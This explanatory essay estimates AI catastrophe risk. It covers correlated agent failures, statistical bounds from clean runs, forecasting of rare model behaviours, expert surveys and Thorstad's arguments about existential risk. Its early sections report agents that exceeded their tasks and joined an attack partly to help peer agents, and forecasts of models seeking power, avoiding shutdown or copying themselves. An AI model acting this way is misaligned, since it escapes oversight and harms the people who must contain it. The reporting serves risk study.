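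If agents acted independently, an event like this would be practically impossible at any low failure rate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack. If they act independently, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one joins, but less than one chance in a million that ten or more do. If they all act together, there is only a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack, but all 1,200 would join it. The average number of attackers is 1.2 in both cases. Independence is therefore more dangerous when one agent could cause a catastrophe, but when it would take hundreds working together, a risk estimate that assumes independence leaves out almost all of the risk.

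The agents had several things in common that could explain the pattern. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from one internal model and roughly 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the agents could influence one another directly. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined partly out of a general tendency to help their "peers". A shared flaw can make copies fail in the same way, and contact between them can spread one agent's failure to others that might otherwise have behaved well.

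Linked failures also make a large test less informative. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cases in the linked group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the correlation among 1,200 agents were only 0.1, they would provide about as much information about the average failure rate as ten independent agents.

### A million clean runs

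By the 3/n rule, a million runs without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 3 in a million per run. That is very little reassurance for a technology used so heavily, because at a million runs a day, a risk of 3 in a million would mean about three catastrophes a day. We don't see catastrophes at that rate, so the real risk must be far below 3 in a million.

More clean runs lower the bound, but growing use can cancel out the benefit. If a billion runs in one year pass without a catastrophe, the bound falls to 3 in a billion per run. If people make ten billion runs the next year, a risk at that bound would produce about thirty catastrophes on average. To keep the total risk over a century below 1 per cent at a steady billion runs a year, the risk per run would have to be below about one in ten trillion. Establishing this by testing would take about thirty trillion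 clean runs, or 30,000 years of use at that rate.

The bound is also sometimes wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a case in which the true probability was known. A random method for ordering the steps of a task had a 1 in 70 (1.43 per cent) chance of succeeding, but never succeeded in 256 trials. The 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 1.17 per cent, which is too low. The probability of 256 failures in a row was about 2.5 per cent, and a 95 per cent bound allows for bad luck of this kind.

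Above all, the rule assumes that runs are independent and that future runs will be like past ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) points out that ordinary margins of error don't cover failures with a common cause, which need a separate assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on statistical guarantees for agents, notes that its own certificates hold only under conditions that audits do not test. A million runs of the same model on similar tasks would provide little evidence about a rare situation that none of them included.

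### Forecasting failures before they happen

Waiting for failures is slow, and waiting for catastrophes would defeat the purpose of predicting them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, tries to predict rare behaviour from much smaller tests. It starts from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still comply once in ten thousand attempts. The paper calls this chance the request's *elicitation probability*, which can differ enormously between requests.

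Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each request in a test set of, say, a thousand.
2. Take the ten highest and measure how quickly the maximum grows as the number of requests rises.
3. Extend that trend to the number of requests the model will receive in use.

The trend is regular because the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of a hundred requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it does so twice more, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. We can then calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer the same way as for years with different risks.

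Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, including forecasts from only a hundred requests, that figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

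They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The questions were multiple-choice and were written by the same model they tested, and the researchers warn that the answers may not reflect what a model would do in an open-ended situation. The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many requests as the test set, but companies' models handle billions of requests a day. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, although real attackers adapt and people find new uses.

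Researchers have since tried other approaches. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) partly reverses a model's safety training so that failures become common enough to count, then uses the count to estimate the original model's rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also studies an altered model, but warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely fails in the ways that matter for the original. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that forecasts like Anthropic's don't give the chance of a violation across all users, because that chance depends on how many users are trying to cause one.

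All these methods need a failure that researchers can recognise, usually in a single answer, so they are useful for estimating how often a model will reveal a dangerous recipe. Loss of control would probably involve many steps and perhaps many agents, and no one has shown that it can be forecast from single answers.

### Control incidents and loss of control

Official assessments treat the 2026 incidents as serious but distinct from loss of control. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It stresses that no agent escaped the secure environment, since AISI had provided the internet access. The AISI incident would probably count as a Deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, because it was easy to contain and caused no known harm.

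According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, three US agencies named this kind of event a "control incident" in October 2026. The article says the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency define it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. An agent that causes a control incident may still be easy to switch off.

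A quick recovery from one incident doesn't prove that the next will be quick. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, calls it "a major warning shot". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation at OpenAI. The answer would help show how far a control incident is from a loss of control, which a count of incidents can't show.

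Eurasia Review calls for a common international record of incidents and near misses, covering the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, how people contained it and what followed. To produce a failure rate, the record would also need to include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong and the safeguards that were on at the time.

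## What do forecasters expect by 2100 and over a thousand years?

No recorded failure of an AI agent has come close to catastrophe, so the probabilities that people give for an AI catastrophe come from judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, has tried to find out why those judgements differ so much. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them about this century and the next thousand years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

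The project grew out of FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 forecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. The tournament's median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put these chances at 0.38 and 2.13 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments about AI, and FRI designed this project partly to find out whether that was true.

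### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament, and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to give more than 10 per cent. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because FRI chose the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

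The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition. It would exclude Yampolskiy's scenario of humans kept safe but powerless if enough of them lived in a large enough economy. One commenter on FRI's summary thought extinction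 was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

| Median forecast of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

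FRI also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. Staff and participants came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This average change is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says that the sceptics would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 1 per cent after such a finding.

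The groups also started from different premises. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

### Carrying the forecasts forward

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. But these figures cover a wider set of outcomes than the forecasts for 2100. The outcomes include extinction, a halving of the human population and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

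We can compare the two horizons by converting the forecasts for 2100 into constant yearly rates. About 77 years remained until the end of 2100, so the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is equivalent to 1 − 0.9988^(1/77), or 0.0016 per cent a year, and the concerned group's 20 per cent to 0.29 per cent a year. The table extends both rates to a thousand years. It does the same for forecasts on another FRI question, the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years at some point before 2100.

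| Group and outcome | Forecast by 2100 | Constant yearly rate | That rate over 1,000 years | Group's own forecast for 1,000 years (wider outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 0.0016% | 1.5% | 30% |
| Sceptics, over 60% killed | 1% | 0.013% | 12% | 30% |
| Concerned, existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.29% | 94% | 40% |
| Concerned, over 60% killed | 32% | 0.50% | 99% | 40% |

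The sceptics' thousand-year forecast is twenty times higher than a constant rate would suggest, while the concerned group's is less than half as high.

The sceptics' forecasts might not imply any rise in yearly risk, because the change of outcome could explain the whole discrepancy. Counting the death of 60 per cent of humanity instead of existential catastrophe raises their constant-rate figure for a thousand years from 1.5 to 12 per cent. To reach 30 per cent at a constant rate, they would need to give the full set of bad outcomes about a 2.7 per cent chance by 2100. They gave mass death alone 1 per cent, so smaller losses of population and very low well-being would need to add only about 1.7 points.

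The yearly risk might also rise because the sceptics expect the dangerous period to start later. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. If nearly all of the sceptics' 30 per cent risk fell after 2450, the risk from then on would be about 0.06 per cent a year. Yet both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. It is unclear why the sceptics expect another three and a half centuries to pass before AI displaces humans in this way, and FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the question as a topic for further research.

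For the concerned group, the discrepancy is worse because the thousand-year question covers a wider set of disasters. The group gave existential catastrophe alone a 20 per cent chance by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant and known, that would imply 94 per cent over a thousand years, and the forecast for the wider set should be higher still. Their forecast was 40 per cent, which at a constant rate would mean only 3.9 per cent by 2100. They must expect the effective yearly rate to fall substantially.

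They may expect a single dangerous transition, followed by either disaster or lasting safety, or they may be unsure whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the yearly risk is a constant 0.9 per cent and a 60 per cent chance that it is negligible. That person would forecast a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and 40 per cent over a thousand years, the same as the concerned group, without expecting the world to become safer. This kind of uncertainty can only lower the effective rate over time, so it can't explain the sceptics' forecasts. On either explanation, people who are very worried about AI don't think this century's risk should be compounded for a thousand years.

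For someone alive in 2100, the two groups' positions are reversed. If we take the forecasts of mass death as a rough guide to the wider outcomes, the sceptics' figures imply about a 29 per cent chance of a very bad outcome in the remaining 923 years, compared with only 12 per cent for the concerned group. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about timing. That seems right, but the sceptics' 30 per cent combines outcomes of very different severity, so it doesn't show that they expect extinction to become likely in the long run. These calculations also treat each group's medians as one person's views, although the median participant may differ between questions.

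### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a larger, continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The survey started in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. FRI also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

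The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities are below, with the yearly rates they imply if each date means the end of that year.

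| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In both scenarios the yearly risk falls by about half after 2050. These experts therefore don't appear to expect a constant risk even within one century, though the medians are too small and round to show precisely how it declines. The speed of progress matters more. The total risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the total risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, compared with about 30 per cent under slow progress.

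AI researchers give higher estimates in surveys that ask a vaguer question. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed researchers since 2016, asks how likely it is that AI will one day wipe out humanity or leave people severely and permanently disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

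The question specifies no date, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly rate. An answer of 10 per cent would mean about 0.14 per cent a year if the researchers had 2100 in mind, but 0.01 per cent a year if they were thinking of the next thousand years. The question also covers disempowerment, which FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes.

A third group of experts considered much smaller disasters over a much shorter time. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* dates the study's three rounds to late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from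 Artificial Intelligence* explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so none of these figures is a forecast of existential catastrophe.

If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome by 2030 would be above 85 per cent. FRI's panel was far less pessimistic about a similar threshold. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi study also counted intangible harms, and its risks surely overlap, but the difference is still large for two panels surveyed within a year of each other.

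Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Ten per cent in a decade is about 1 per cent a year. If that yearly risk stayed constant, the cumulative risk would reach 54 per cent by 2100 and 99.997 per cent in a thousand years. Neither man said it would stay constant, and a warning about the coming decade is more naturally read as a claim about one dangerous transition than about a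 lasting yearly risk.

### How much the numbers can support

The estimates depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. That audience had chosen to attend, but researchers also choose whether to answer a survey, and only about 10 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted did so. Portfolio adds that the AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

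Researchers may also know a great deal about AI and little about the arguments for catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. The FRI sceptics are some evidence for the second explanation, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

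The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds by 2098.

Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge. Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 2 per cent, a factor of 20,000, and their mean was 0.46 per cent, nearly four times the median. If the yearly risk stayed constant, using the mean instead of the median would raise their total for a thousand years from 1.5 to 5.8 per cent. The eleven sceptics' forecasts were also not fully independent, because seeing respected peers change their minds was one of the things most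 likely to make a participant do the same.

Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that later occurred. These misses are a good reason to distrust the sceptics' date of 2450, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the two sides often agreed about near-term progress and still disagreed about what it would lead to.

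Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions resolved within two years, and nobody will be able to score a thousand-year forecast in time to use the result. Even the forecasts for 2100 will be hard to judge. Suppose someone today thinks the sceptics' forecast of 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's forecast of 20 per cent are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that person should raise the probability that the sceptics were right from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

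## Does a large cumulative risk make long-run dangers the priority?

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that a high risk of existential catastrophe weakens the case for making its reduction the top priority, if the risk stays high in later centuries. Suppose the more worried forecasters are right, and humanity has a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If every later century is as dangerous, the chance of lasting another three thousand years is about one in 800. Humanity can then expect a short future whatever people do now, so making one century safer adds little expected value.

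Several well-known estimates are close to 20 per cent. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by the same date. Ord attributes almost none of his total to natural risks, which he thinks have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of destroying humanity's future in the next century. He puts climate change at one in a thousand. Much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

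### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

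v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century, worth v, and a future that is again worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

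f × r × v/r = fv

The benefit of a 10 per cent cut in the risk does not depend on how large the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter in exactly the same proportion.

| Risk per century | Extra chance of survival from a 10% cut | Value of surviving this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 century |
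| 2% | 0.2 points | 50 centuries | 0.1 century |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500 centuries | 0.1 century |

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. If we instead compare cuts of one percentage point, a cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, for example because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much and so on, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, these figures become 4.5 and almost 50,000. Faster growth makes every cut more valuable, but the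 increase is far larger when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit from the growth.

Extending the cut to every future century doesn't change the result much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) presents Thorstad's argument that work on existential risk is worth more if the risk is actually low. The argument is not that hopeful people are safer, as the title might suggest. Thorstad points out that, oddly, people who quote frightening figures to win support for this work may be weakening the case for it.

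A tenth of a century is also small only compared with the enormous figures advocates often use. With ten billion people alive, it comes to 100 billion years of life. Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a rough price for the best global health charities. At that price, cutting this century's total extinction risk by a tenth would be worth about $10 trillion. So existential risk can still be important under the simple model, but work on it falls on the same scale as other ways of helping people, and how it compares depends on its cost and its chance of success.

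### Totals that nobody controls

Larger figures usually come from multiplying a small change in probability by the size of a very long future. In Bostrom's scenario, a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which gives 10^16 future lives. He infers that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 is 10^8.

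The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad objects that the reduction has to be in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. That is a far larger improvement than it sounds. If the risk is the same in every century, even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long requires keeping it below about two in a million per century, instead of 20 per cent.

Generations would also have to cooperate without being able to bargain with or punish one another. Suppose the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To make up for it, 100,000 later generations would have to reduce their risk to zero. People today can pass laws and found institutions, but they can't make later generations keep them.

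The share of cumulative risk that comes from distant centuries therefore adds almost nothing to the case for acting now. It even weakens that case, because later dangers shorten the future that today's efforts could save. This is a problem for anyone who argues for work on AI on the grounds that catastrophe is nearly certain over thousands of years, since that near certainty depends on the risk persisting.

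### Dangers in the background

Removing one danger is worth less if others remain. Thorstad illustrates this with a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would cut the risk by 1 per cent, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting a million years. They didn't allow for the chance that something else would end that future first.

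Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three estimates of the biological risk. The table shows how Thorstad's corrections change the cost of saving a year of life under one of these estimates.

| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological part cut in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological part cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |
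| Total risk of 1% per century, biological part cut in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Under their highest estimate of the biological risk, the third row would be $250 to $1,000. Most of these prices are well above the $100 that Thorstad uses for global health. But they depend on the assumption that $250 billion would buy only a 1 per cent cut, and a cheaper or more effective programme would lower them.

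In the constant-risk model, removing a fraction f of this century's AI risk is worth fv times AI's share of the total risk, where v is the value of one century. If AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk per century, removing all of its risk for one century is worth half a century. Removing it for good would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine. If AI were the only danger, removing it for good would make the value of the future infinite in this model. Nearly all the benefit of permanently removing AI risk therefore depends on what happens to the other risks.

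*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a reasonable objection to applying these figures to every long-run problem. Only extinction would leave nobody to benefit later. If a nuclear war destroyed civilisation, humanity could still survive for a very long time, until an asteroid or supervolcano killed everyone. Greenhouse gases emitted today would make the lives of people in that period worse. So if much of the 20 per cent consists of catastrophes that humanity would survive, the risk is a weaker reason for ignoring the distant future than the simple model suggests.

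The size of the future population matters too. Thorstad complains that estimates of future lives often describe how many people a planet could support instead of how many are likely to be born. He cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which families settle at an average of 1.66 children and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 is at least 300,000 times larger. But a projection of birth rates over many centuries is also very uncertain, and this one leaves out digital minds, whose numbers wouldn't depend on human birth rates.

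### The time of perils

The future can be very valuable despite high risk if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations that discover how to destroy themselves. Some do so, while others learn to control their powers and survive what he called the "time of perils".

Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. The safe world that follows is worth v(1 − s)/s. In Thorstad's version of the model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

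fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second part multiplies the chance that the cut saves humanity this century (f × r) by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe world. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent per century.

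| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula give it for 0.01 per cent.)

The cut is worth much more than a tenth of a century only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and, if they survive, will probably live a long and happy life, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take today, and would do better to enjoy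 the time left.

In this model, however, a higher risk can make a cut more valuable. The term r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, a proportional cut becomes more valuable as the risk rises, up to 50 per cent per century. If it lasts ten centuries, this holds only up to 10 per cent. If all the danger falls in a single century, a higher risk always makes the cut more valuable. Thorstad's objection therefore applies fully to the recurring model but barely applies to the one-time model of AI risk, in which people get through one dangerous transition and are then safe.

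A measure's value also depends on how long it works. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to changing risks and counts in years instead of centuries. In one example, the world lasts at most 10,000 years, and the yearly risk is 0.2229 per cent for the first century, which adds up to 20 per cent, and 0.01 per cent after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth about 29 years of human life at today's level, while halving it for the whole century is worth about 600. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229 per cent throughout, the five-year measure would be worth only two and a half years.

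If there is a time of perils, the argument supports working now to prevent catastrophes during that period, because the distant future is at stake. It gives hardly any reason to start now on dangers expected in the year 4000.

### Wisdom, wealth and distance

A fall from 20 to 0.01 per cent is a two-thousandfold reduction in risk, which needs an explanation. Technology causes most of the present danger, and future technology will presumably be more powerful. Thorstad examines three possible causes of lasting safety and finds none strong enough to produce such a large fall.

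Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that greater unity would make governments care about the whole world's safety instead of only their own country's. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times as much at stake as either of them. Thorstad estimates that unity would raise the stakes for large countries at most twentyfold. Patience is also limited, because although some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

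The twentyfold limit is less convincing than it looks, because safety need not rise in proportion to how concerned people are. Two countries in an arms race may both take risks that neither wants, and an agreement to end the race could reduce the danger by far more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad argues more convincingly that nobody has explained how such agreements would come about soon and then last for thousands of centuries.

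A second possibility is that richer societies will buy more safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner built this idea into a model of economic growth in 2020, in which the risk at any time is

risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Aschenbrenner showed that under certain conditions, a society that divided its resources in the best way would shift towards safety quickly enough that risk, after rising for a time, would fall exponentially towards zero. Because the risks would add up to a finite total, humanity would have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

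Thorstad thinks this is probably the best of the three arguments, but he has several objections to the original version, which Aschenbrenner later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In that version consumption causes the risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and Ord thinks researching it would be a bad idea. An AI system that supervises others could be dangerous too, because it would need wide access to them and could do great damage if it failed.

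Finally, the model describes what a society should do, which may differ from what it will do. A country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit, because the rest of the world becomes safer too, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others. People who believe the risk is high also tend to believe that governments have spent far too little on reducing it, which is evidence that resources have not been divided optimally so far.

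The third possibility is settling other planets. An asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But natural dangers make up so little of Ord's one-in-six estimate that removing all of them would hardly change it. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would leave a few colonists on Mars alone. He also thinks that people who could design a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars. Settlements light years apart would have more warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting two millennia.

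*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. Some might cut off contact with the rest, give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster and live on for a long time in Neolithic conditions. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. If a single AI could reach them all, the chance would be close to 20 per cent. Distance therefore protects people much better against accidents than against an opponent that searches for them.

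### AI as a way out

Thorstad leaves a fourth possibility out of both versions of this argument. Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under one authority that could manage every other risk. He explains in a footnote that this possibility raises questions too difficult for a paper to cover. *Space settlement and the time of perils* says that this omission "puts a big asterisk on his argument". The omission is understandable in a general survey of existential risk, but this possibility is the most important one for anyone whose main worry is AI.

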